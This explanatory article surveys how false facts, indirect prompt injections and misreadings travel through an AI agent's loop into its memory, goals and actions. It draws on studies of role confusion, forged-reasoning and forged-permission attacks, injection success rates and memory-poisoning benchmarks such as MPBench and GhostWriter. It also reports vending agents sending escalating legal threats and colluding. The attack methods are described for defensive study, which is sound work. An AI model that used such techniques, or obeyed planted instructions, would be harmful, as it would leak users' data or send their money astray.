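# How corrupted inputs reach an AI agent's memory, goals and actions

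## The agent loop and the meaning of corruption

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, decides what to do next and the surrounding software does it. The model acts through tools, which are functions that search the web, read and send email, edit files or place orders. People use agents to write software and handle correspondence, and researchers have had them run simulated businesses. An agent learns much of what it needs to know about a task while it works, from web pages, messages and tool results that somebody else wrote. Some of that material is wrong, occasionally because somebody made it wrong on purpose.

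A chatbot that reads a false document gives a bad answer, which a person can ignore. An agent can store the false information, change its goals because of it, build a plan on it, and send money or data to the wrong place a week later. How far the error spreads depends on the agent's design, which is fairly simple.

### The loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs a typical agent loop, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either replies to the user, which ends the loop, or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. To handle a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The surrounding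 software is usually called the harness, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and the harness together.

Five variables describe the same cycle. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, which is anything it reads during its work, such as a web page, an email, a tool result or a screen image. It holds a retained state mₜ, an objective gₜ and a plan pₜ, and it takes an action aₜ.

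| Step | In notation | How corruption shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | oₜ arrives | The content misrepresents the world or the user's wishes |
| Update the retained state | mₜ = update(mₜ₋₁, oₜ) | A falsehood stays in the context, or goes into persistent memory and comes back in a later session |
| Keep or change the objective | gₜ = objective(gₜ₋₁, mₜ) | The agent pursues something the user never asked for |
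| Reuse or revise the plan | pₜ = pₜ₋₁, or revise(pₜ₋₁, mₜ, gₜ) | The steps rest on a false assumption |
| Act | aₜ = choose(mₜ, gₜ, pₜ) | The agent sends, buys or deletes the wrong thing |
| Observe the result | oₜ₊₁ = what comes back after aₜ | The consequences of the error return as new input |

Strictly, the objective and the plan are part of the retained state, since the agent carries them from one step to the next. They have separate letters because a false belief does a different kind of damage once it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for defending agents, also treats the plan as a separate variable, which the model either revises or reuses at a given step. Codex has a tool for updating its plan. In a simpler agent, the plan may be just a sentence the model wrote at an earlier step.

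Codex resends the whole conversation with every call, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin says this is done for efficiency, because the server can then reuse its earlier computation. But a false sentence that enters the conversation at step 3 is also sent to the model again at every later step unless something removes it.

### Context, compaction and persistent memory

A model's context is the text it reads when it produces its next step. Every model has a limit on the length of this text, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a long task reaches this limit, the harness has to discard some of the text.

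Compaction replaces the long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In an early version for Codex, the user typed a command, the model wrote a summary, and the summary became the new input. Codex now compacts automatically past a threshold, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's models, calls compaction "lossy by design" and explains that the whole transcript, including user messages, the model's own remarks, tool results and earlier summaries, goes into one new summary. A claim from a stranger's email and a request from the user can end up side by side in that summary, with nothing to tell them apart.

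Tool-result clearing is a lighter measure. The harness replaces old tool outputs with short placeholders but keeps the record that each call took place, on the assumption that the agent can fetch the data again if needed. This can remove a hostile email from the context, but it doesn't remove what the model wrote after reading the email, so a wrong conclusion can remain in the context after the email is gone.

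Persistent memory lies outside the context, in files or databases that later sessions can read. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business with only the latest 30,000 tokens of history in view, plus three such stores: a scratchpad, a table of named entries and a database that the agent could search by meaning. Writing to a store and reading from it are separate events. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer in that test, wrote a long summary to the scratchpad every day but never retrieved it, so a falsehood that remained only there would not have affected its later actions.

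### False facts, hostile instructions and misreadings

A corrupted input is an observation that misrepresents the world or the user's wishes, whether by accident or by design. It may be false information, such as an out-of-date manual or a supplier's lie. *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to the vending test, adds adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries to a full simulated year of business, according to Epoch AI. Futurism reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 struggled on it mostly from "having too much trust in its environment and its suppliers", and in one case paid a supplier before it had an order specification.

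A corrupted input may also be a hostile instruction, text that directs the agent to do something its user never asked for. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction is hidden in content the agent reads while working, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Yu and colleagues count four places where an attacker can interfere with the loop: the user's query, the plan, the action and the observation. A stranger with no access to the agent can most easily reach the observation, by placing content where the agent will encounter it. The agent receives instructions and data as text in one prompt. Codex attaches a role to each message to signal how much weight the content should have, but the role only guides the model and doesn't enforce that weight.

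A false fact can have the same effect as a hostile instruction. For example, a false statement about what the user wants is a factual claim, but an agent that accepts it will behave just as if it had received an order.

Finally, an agent can misread a true input. In that case oₜ is not corrupted in the strict sense, and the corruption starts in the update, which produces a false mₜ. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a list of the possible actions on each live web page it visited. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model named something that was not on the list, most commonly a search box or similar element that suited its strategy but did not exist on the page. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could partly predict the mistake before the model began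 its answer (it scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect), so the problem began before the action. The error rate is weak evidence about stronger agents, because the model is small and the experiment allowed it only to click, scroll, type and hover.

The invented search box has elements of two faults that Wang and colleagues distinguish. An "integration" fault occurs when the agent misreads or drops an observation in its input, while a fabrication asserts something the agent never observed. Their study also suggests that inputs are not to blame for every failure. They traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to their origins and found that only 10 began in the phase where an agent interprets a result, while 58 began in deciding or executing. An AI model annotated the runs, which came from collections of failures in ordinary tasks, so these proportions may not hold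 for agents under attack.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. The distinction between error and failure matters for an agent with a memory because a false note (an error) can sit in a database for months before anything goes wrong for the user (a failure).

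Many errors never get that far. Redundancy, deliberate or accidental, may stop an error on the way. The system may also never use the false part of its state, or may overwrite it first. An error that is present but undetected is called latent.

An external fault can do harm only if the system also has a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that enables the external one to do harm. An email that misstates the user's wishes cannot harm an agent that never learns its user's wishes from email. The taxonomy divides human-made faults into malicious and nonmalicious ones, but the chain from fault to error to failure is the same for both. One chain can lead to another, because a component's failure is an external fault for any component that depends on it. For example, a session that stores a false note has failed, in a small way, to supply later sessions with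 accurate memory.

The old scheme fits language models poorly in one respect. An integrity check can confirm that a stored item is exactly what somebody saved, but Wang and colleagues point out that an intact item in an agent's memory can still be wrong, because its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from. A piece of information's provenance is the record of where it came from and who vouches for it.

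### The invoice email

Suppose an agent handles a small firm's mail, and the owner asks it to go through the morning's messages and send a client an invoice. One message falsely says the owner wants every invoice copied to an outside address. This case adapts an example from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026).

The email is the observation o. The agent believes it, so m now contains a false statement about the owner's wishes. The objective g changes from sending the client an invoice to sending the client an invoice with a copy to the outside address. The plan p gains a step, and the action a sends the copy. The next observation confirms that both messages went out and gives no sign of a problem.

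In this example, the email is the fault, and the vulnerability is that the agent will learn its user's preferences from strangers. The false preference is the error, and the failure occurs when the copy leaves the firm. The client still receives the invoice, so a check on whether the agent finished the task would not detect the failure. Wang and colleagues account for this by specifying a task through its authorised actions as well as its outcome. An agent that reaches the right outcome still fails if it does something it had no permission to do.

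If the agent had kept no memory between sessions, the attack would have affected only the invoices the agent sent that morning. The next session would begin without the false preference, though the agent could pick it up again by rereading the email. With persistent memory, the agent may save the preference as it would any other useful fact about its user. When it retrieves the note next month, it copies that month's invoice too, even if the attacker has sent nothing more and the original email has been deleted. Between invoices, the note is a latent error and the agent's behaviour looks normal.

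### The delivery date

In the other case, from Backlund and Petersson, nobody was trying to fool the agent. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock from suppliers by email and told a second agent, which stood in for a worker on site, to fill the vending machine.

After an order, the supplier sends a confirmation with an expected arrival date, which is the observation o and is accurate. On the morning of that date, the agent treats the goods as having arrived, so m is now false. The objective g is still to run the machine at a profit. The plan p calls for restocking, and the action a is an instruction to restock. But the goods may come later in the day, and the second agent reports that they are not in the inventory. This new observation is also true, and it contradicts m. Waiting for the arrival email or checking the inventory again later would have fixed the problem.

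The models usually tried to solve a problem that did not exist. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model declared the business closed, discovered that the $2 fee was still being charged, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and then sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats every day. By then its goal g had also changed, from selling snacks to winning a dispute. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, until it noticed from the date on an email that the delivery had come after its attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

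The fault here is internal to the model, which treats an expected delivery as if it had already happened. The supplier's email activates that fault, leading to an error (the belief that the stock is there) and then a failure (an empty machine). These models date from early 2025, and the best current ones evidently cope better. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported on a version in which three newer models ran competing machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but the rules differ too much to compare that figure with the 2025 scores.

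An agent with no memory would have avoided the delivery mistake, but it would not have been much use. With no record of an expected delivery date, it would have to check the inventory each morning, and would see what was really there. It would also have no record of placing an order, and might well place it again. Backlund and Petersson did not test an agent with no memory, but they did vary how much recent history GPT-4o mini could see, from 10,000 to 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more history did worse. This is only weak evidence, because they ran each setting five times and the results varied widely between runs.

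## How an agent comes to accept a corrupted input

An agent can accept an observation as a fact, which is a matter of belief, or as an order, which is a matter of authority. The vending agents that tried to restock before their goods arrived mistakenly believed the goods were there, but nobody had told them to do anything wrong. A web page may contain an instruction to upload the user's files without making any factual claim. An agent that complies gives a stranger's text the same authority as its user's instructions.

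An agent can accept a corrupted input by believing a false claim or by obeying an instruction it should ignore, and a defense against one may not stop the other. An agent that ignores every instruction in its email can still pay a fake invoice if it believes the debt is real. Checking every fact may not stop an agent from obeying a bare instruction, because an instruction is neither true nor false.

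Sometimes an input leads an agent to believe that an action is already authorized. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that pays is applying a sensible rule, that approved refunds get paid, to an approval that may not exist, rather than taking orders from the sender. The false preference in the invoice email worked the same way.

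### How a model works out who is speaking

People usually know that they are reading an email before they read it, but a language model has no separate channel that identifies where a text came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single stream of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Role labels, such as user or tool, are tags in that stream, and the model learns during training what they imply. When it runs, the model uses the tag as one clue to who is speaking, along with the text's vocabulary, phrasing and position.

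Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model may use tool results as information but must never follow instructions in them. Training against attacks makes models follow the ranking more reliably. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train Astra to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's tests of resistance to users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

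A ranking only helps if the model assigns the text to the right speaker. A direct attack arrives under the user's tag and sounds like a user, so the model only has to rank it correctly. An indirect attack arrives under the tool tag but may sound like the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. One would expect this gap if recognising the speaker is harder than ranking the text, though the two sets of attacks may also have differed in difficulty.

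### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues studied how models assign text to speakers. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) to identify the tag. Since the passages were identical, the probe could only learn how the tags affected the activations. They then applied the probe to real conversations with the tags changed.

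Across four open models, user-written text placed inside tool tags still registered as 76% to 88% user text and at most 20% tool text. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning registered as 85% reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. Passages registered less as the developer's instructions the later they appeared in the stream, and adding the proper tags made no difference. This may explain why long developer instructions become less effective.

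The researchers call this role confusion, and it predicts which attacks succeed. They took a command to leak a file, placed the same command in web pages with surrounding text from 212 templates, and sampled 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The relationship also held among the templates that claimed to come from the user, so the wording of that claim can't be the whole explanation, though some templates may have looked more like familiar attacks than others.

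In another of their experiments, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to leak a file. The instruction alone succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When the page also contained text imitating the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. In tests that varied the forged reasoning, absurd justifications did about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), while rewording the same argument in a different style cut success from 61% to 10%. A model that was judging the justification on its merits should have rejected the absurd ones. It seems to have treated the text as a conclusion it had already reached.

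The probes need access to a model's internals, and Ye and colleagues used them on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They argue that current models resist attacks mostly by memorising familiar patterns, and that new phrasings will keep getting through. More recent training may have improved how well models perceive roles. Nobody can tell from a low attack success rate alone, because memorising patterns and perceiving roles better would both lower it.

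### Detecting a change of task

In an earlier paper, *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues looked for a simpler signal, a change in the model's internal representation of its task when it reads a document. They recorded the activations at the last token of the user's request and again after the model had read the request and the document together, then subtracted one from the other. They used a linear classifier to predict from the difference whether the document contained an instruction.

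The classifier scored above 0.99 on six models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers had trained it on harmless inserted tasks, such as trivia questions, yet it also caught malicious instructions and attempts to bypass safety training. It seems to respond to what the model treats as an instruction, since a question phrased as a direct order triggered it more than the same question occurring naturally in a passage.

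This fits with role confusion, since a model can register that a new task has arrived and still attribute it to the wrong speaker. But the method detects only one of the two kinds of acceptance. It would miss a false delivery date in a document, because the false date adds no task. The setup, a trusted request followed by a block of outside text, was also simpler than most agent work.

### How often indirect injection succeeds

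Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test so far, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

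About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable (4.82%), followed by those that operated a computer through its screen (3.13%) and those that wrote code (2.51%). Models that did better on a hard science test tended to be more robust, but the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance. The model's family, and presumably its training, mattered more.

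Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as upper bounds on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates also include every failed draft, even those by inexperienced participants, which lowers them. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models, so a low average rate is poor protection against someone who already has a good attack.

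Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now publish results on Gray Swan's benchmark alongside their own tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison that includes models from other companies. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives results for browser agents with and without the protective software around the model.

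| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | not given | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, with safeguards | 0.5% | not given | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
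| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan | not given | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | not given | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | not given | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% | not given | OpenAI |

Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical one the attacker had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

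Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed, but by less than if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance. In that case, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, since the chance of all of them failing would be 0.822 to the power of 200. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others.

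Opus 5 has the best browser result so far. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. But Opus 4.8 had already reached zero in 129 browser environments with its safeguards on and extended thinking off, so the result may not be due entirely to the new model. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. They are test scenarios, though, and real attackers can adapt to the defences they meet. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

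### Invented page elements and misread screens

Making an agent better at resisting hostile instructions does not stop it from misjudging its input. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures of perception as defects inside the agent, and indirect injection as an outside attack that works because the agent fails to separate instructions from content.

An agent can form a false belief with no attacker present, as when a model invented search boxes in the study by Aghzal and colleagues. In one of the 300 tasks, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that was not on its list of possible actions, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

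The model seems to have decided to search and then supplied the element that searching required. When the researchers removed the valid action a model had chosen and reran the step, the model invented an action in 38% of cases.

Their other experiments suggest that the current page is only one source of the agent's beliefs about it. The researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the action list at steps where it had chosen correctly. In about half of those steps, the model had used the same element before and could recover the element's name from its history of earlier actions. Using this history makes the agent more robust to a corrupt list and presumably also slower to detect that a page has changed, though the study did not test this.

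The researchers could also steer the model away from its mistakes by using the direction in its activations that best predicted an invented element. This corrected 85% of the inventions, but it also turned 7% of valid actions into invented ones. Much of the effect disappeared when they presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format. Adjusting selected internal components fixed at most 8.9% of the errors. The direction was a useful signal of the false belief, but it depended on how the page was presented, and the researchers could not fully explain where the belief came from.

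This model received the page as text, so it could not misread a screenshot. An agent that works from images must also identify words, buttons and layout from pixels, and it can form a false belief if it misreads them. A screenshot also makes it harder to judge how much authority a piece of text has, because the site's own controls and a stranger's advertisement appear in the same image with no tags to separate them. In the competition, attackers could place text in sidebars and advertisements. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer from screenshots, compared with 8.9% when it used tools. It is harder to establish how much misreading contributes to agent failures overall, since the false belief may become visible only many steps later.

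### The build script in the README

A README, the file that introduces a software project, often includes an instruction to run a build script. A coding agent should normally follow that instruction when a user asks it to get a downloaded project working. If the user asked only for a summary of the README, the agent should report the instruction without running the script.

Abdelnabi and colleagues set the standard in 2024 that an agent should never treat outside data as an instruction, even a harmless one. By that standard, running the script is a malfunction in both cases, but an agent that kept to it could not follow a project's own setup guide. In a later paper, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reject the standard, pointing out that much of what an agent reads is instructional by design, including replies from other people and the skill files that teach it new procedures.

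Their alternative comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. They ask who made the request, who receives the result, whose interests are at stake, what the action is, and under what authority it takes place. For the README, the authority is the user's request to get the project working. That request doesn't cover uploading the user's passwords, even if the instruction to do so appears in large type at the top of the file. Hiding an instruction is good evidence of bad intent, but the instruction is illegitimate because the user didn't authorize it.

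Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant had permission to reply or made a neutral request. The user had sometimes authorised replies and sometimes asked only for a summary, so the correct response to the same email could differ, and a filter that reads only the email can't be right in both cases. Two existing filters could barely tell the false claims of permission from the neutral clauses, scoring 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

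The models did badly for a different reason. Llama-3.3-70B correctly replied in over 97% of cases when the user allowed it, but it also replied about half the time when the user had asked only for a summary. The claim of permission made little difference (54.0% with it, 49.8% without). A version of the same model trained to resist injections did worse, replying to 88.2% of those emails with the claim and 85.1% without. One explanation the researchers offer is that these emails didn't look like typical attacks, and the training had taught the model to resist that look rather than to check what the user had authorised.

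More capable models are also vulnerable to false claims of permission. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both attacker and target, and the attacker could revise its emails over up to 45 attempts per scenario. The unrevised emails succeeded less than 1% of the time, but with revision the attacker eventually succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, most often by making a forged approval look like an earlier message from the user. The best emails also succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacker could read the agent's standing instructions, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

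Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can solve this completely. Their proof compares two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same information, including the results of any checks it has made. In one, the user gave permission, and in the other, an attacker invented it. The agent can't tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other. The proof does not show that such pairs always exist in practice. That depends on what the agent can verify, for example by asking the user or checking a sender's cryptographic signature.

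The README is a good example. Nearly all build scripts do what their READMEs describe, so an agent that sets up projects has good reason to run them, and will also run some that don't. The agent may have judged authority correctly, since the user did want the project built, but it wrongly believed the README's description of the script. It can't verify that description from the README alone, so it would have to inspect the script, check who published it, or run it where it can do no damage. Developers can also limit the harm by keeping untrusted text away from the decisions about which actions to take.

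Users can help an agent judge what it is authorised to do by stating the limits. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's message combined a task the user had authorised with a request to email an outsider, which the user had not approved, and the message contained no forged permission. GPT-5.2 sent the email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

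## How accepted content is written into persistent memory

A false claim that an agent accepts outlasts the session only if something writes it to persistent memory. Writing also involves choices, such as what to keep and how to phrase it, that can turn an accurate observation into a false memory.

### Who decides what to save

Memory systems follow two main designs. In one, the model doing the task calls a memory tool like any other tool, which is how the vending agents used their scratchpads. The developer specifies what to save in the model's standing instructions, often vaguely. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has instructed its model to save relevant or important information.

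When the model writes to memory, it can see the user's request, the document, the role tags and its own reasoning, so it has enough information to tell that a sentence came from an email. But it may write only a sentence or two, and whatever it leaves out is unavailable in later sessions.

In the other design, a separate manager, often a second model, extracts memories from the conversation. The manager receives only what the harness passes on, which may not include the reason the agent opened a document. It discards whatever doesn't look worth keeping. The manager may still save something from every interaction, whereas a model with a memory tool can save nothing by not calling it.

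Systems also differ in how much they rewrite content before saving it. Among the five that Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Letta saves whole interactions, while Mem0 and ExpeL transform the content first. A verbatim copy keeps any harmful part of a message along with the words that identify who wrote it. Rewriting sometimes removes the harmful part, but it can also remove those identifying words.

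### The customer who prefers metric units

Suppose a user in Ohio asks her agent to summarise a letter from a German customer, who mentions that he prefers metric units. The agent summarises it correctly, but then adds "prefers metric units" to its file of facts about the user. Next month it gives her the dimensions of a bookshelf in centimetres. The error began when the agent saved the customer's preference as hers, even though the letter was true, the agent had understood it, and nobody had attacked the agent.

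When an agent reads in a document that a customer wants X and saves this to the user's profile, it may leave out the customer because the preference looks like the useful part. Anyone reading the profile later will assume that the entry describes the user, so "a document says that a customer wants X" has become "the user wants X". The agent can also drop the source of a claim about the user. If it saves "a stranger's email says the user wants X" as "the user wants X", it no longer has any reason to doubt the claim.

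The claim can also gain authority once it is in memory. At the start of each session, Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, copies its persistent memory into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. A sentence from the customer's letter can therefore enter one session as a tool result, the lowest level of the instruction hierarchy, and appear in the next session as part of the system prompt, the highest level.

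If an agent writes the same memory entry for a claim whether it came from the user or a stranger, even a more careful model cannot distinguish the two cases by reading only the memory store. The agent could return to the original source only if the entry recorded where to find it. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for tracking provenance in current systems.

A rule against saving facts about the user from documents would have prevented this mistake, but it would also stop the agent from learning about a food allergy from the user's doctor. It would be better to save the whole claim, such as "the customer prefers metric units, according to his letter of 3 May". This takes a few more words but is more useful, because the agent can apply the preference when it writes to the customer.

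It is unclear how often agents make this mistake when nobody is attacking them. Dash and colleagues wrote 2,997 harmless test cases, including some in which the agent should save nothing, but they report the results only as a measure of how often defences raise false alarms.

### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues studied attacks by an outsider who can only put content where the agent will encounter it. This attacker cannot read or edit the agent's memory, pose as its user or find out which model it runs on. The researchers identified four channels through which such content can reach persistent memory.

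1. **Explicit instruction.** Something in the context tells the agent to save a piece of information, and the agent saves it as told.
2. **Standing policy.** The developer has told the model to save certain kinds of information, and the model judges that the new content qualifies.
3. **Compaction.** The context nears its limit or the session ends, and the agent condenses the history into persistent memory.
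4. **Experience turned into procedure.** The agent finishes an unfamiliar task and writes up the steps as a skill to reuse.

The customer's preference probably entered through the standing policy. A corrupted skill can do more damage than a false fact because the agent carries out a skill's steps but only uses a fact in its reasoning.

The researchers also list nine vulnerabilities that leave these channels open. Two are forms of role confusion in the model, which can mistake data for instructions and one source for another. Two more are in the prompts, where the policies for saving are vague and the compaction prompts include no instruction to separate trusted from untrusted material.

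The other five weaknesses are in the software. Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the save, and nothing inspects a new skill. All sources share one context. Outsiders can influence when compaction happens by supplying long documents that help fill the context. Finally, some agents revise their skills after using them and treat every run without an error message as a success, so later versions build on a harmful step instead of removing it. The count of nine is somewhat arbitrary, since the missing checks on entries and on skills are the same weakness in two places. Because these five weaknesses are in the software, a better model would fix only part of the problem.

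### MPBench

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks in six classes, to measure how often these writes succeed. The agent encounters the hostile content while performing an ordinary task, such as reading a document or handling email. A separate model then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's intended entry or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the user asks a related question, and the researchers check whether the entry affects the response.

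The tests covered OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The table's "used" columns count only cases in which the agent had already stored the entry.

| What the agent encounters | Stored, OpenClaw | Stored, Hermes | Used, OpenClaw | Used, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to save something | 18.25% | 42.67% | 44.23% | 86.33% |
| A command that takes effect after a common reply from the user | 67.89% | 76.00% | 13.79% | 92.76% |
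| A claim repeated until compaction | 45.10% | 85.17% | 11.31% | 69.86% |
| A plausible false fact | 8.33% | 64.50% | 5.93% | 42.12% |
| A made-up record of a past success | 31.67% | 73.33% | 11.72% | 35.45% |
| A harmful step in a procedure that becomes a skill | not applicable | 58.33% | not applicable | 61.67% |

On average, OpenClaw stored the attacker's entry in 34.25% of cases and Hermes in 66.67%. For plausible false facts, multiplying the two rates gives a larger difference over the whole path, with about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes.

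Dash and colleagues conclude that agents are easier to exploit when they write to memory and retrieve from it more aggressively. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, and loads stored entries into every session. OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the model calls a search tool. Aggressive writing and retrieval also help an agent with long tasks, so making it safer may make it less useful.

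The study compares only two agents, and they differ in several ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the saving policy. The pattern across attacks still supports the policy as an explanation for the gap between them. That gap was widest for plausible facts, where the model has to judge whether something is worth saving, and much smaller for commands that wait for the user's reply. OpenClaw stored these delayed commands far more often than immediate ones, perhaps because the write seemed to follow from the user's reply.

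The rates may also differ in real use. The benchmark put emails, Slack messages and web pages in a block labelled as external, with an instruction not to trust it. A real agent would fetch the content itself and might receive no such warning.

### Why prompt-injection defences miss the write

Prompt-injection filters look for commands aimed at the agent, so they can miss a false claim that contains no command. Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences against their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a model with 70 billion parameters as a guard. It caught 84.44% of attacks with overt signs such as commands, but only 42.50% of those that resembled ordinary content.

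Retraining was of limited help. It raised the share of disguised attacks caught by PIGuard, a much smaller detector, from 18.34% to 46.66%, but PIGuard became slightly worse at catching overt attacks, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. A version of PromptArmor adapted to memory attacks caught fewer attacks overall than the original.

The text alone isn't enough to decide whether an entry belongs in memory, as with the emails that claimed permission to reply. "I prefer metric units" belongs in the user's profile if she wrote it, but not if her customer did. Dash and colleagues therefore argue for checks at the point of writing to memory, when the software can compare a proposed entry with its source.

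### Poisoning memory with a single email

Early attacks required more access than most outsiders have. In AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues, 2024), the attacker had to place entries directly in the agent's memory or knowledge base. In MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025), the attacker only had to talk to the agent and lead it to carry out and save a malicious plan. Torres and colleagues point out that, for a personal assistant, even that would require getting into the user's account.

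A later attack, Zombie Agents, worked through web pages that the agent read. Torres and colleagues object that it relied on the agent storing the same text hundreds of times, which would fail against any memory system that removes duplicates. Their own attack, GhostWriter, reaches the agent through its tools, using a single email or calendar invitation. For example, the message may present the attacker's email address as a colleague's new one. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the email goes to the attacker.

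In one experiment, each of five memory systems processed a simulated office week, then received a hostile message and later an ordinary request. The experiment covered 16 scenarios, each run five times with each of four models. The systems stored the hostile content about 98% of the time, and it changed the agent's later behaviour about 60% of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform content before saving it, stored it less than 100% of the time.

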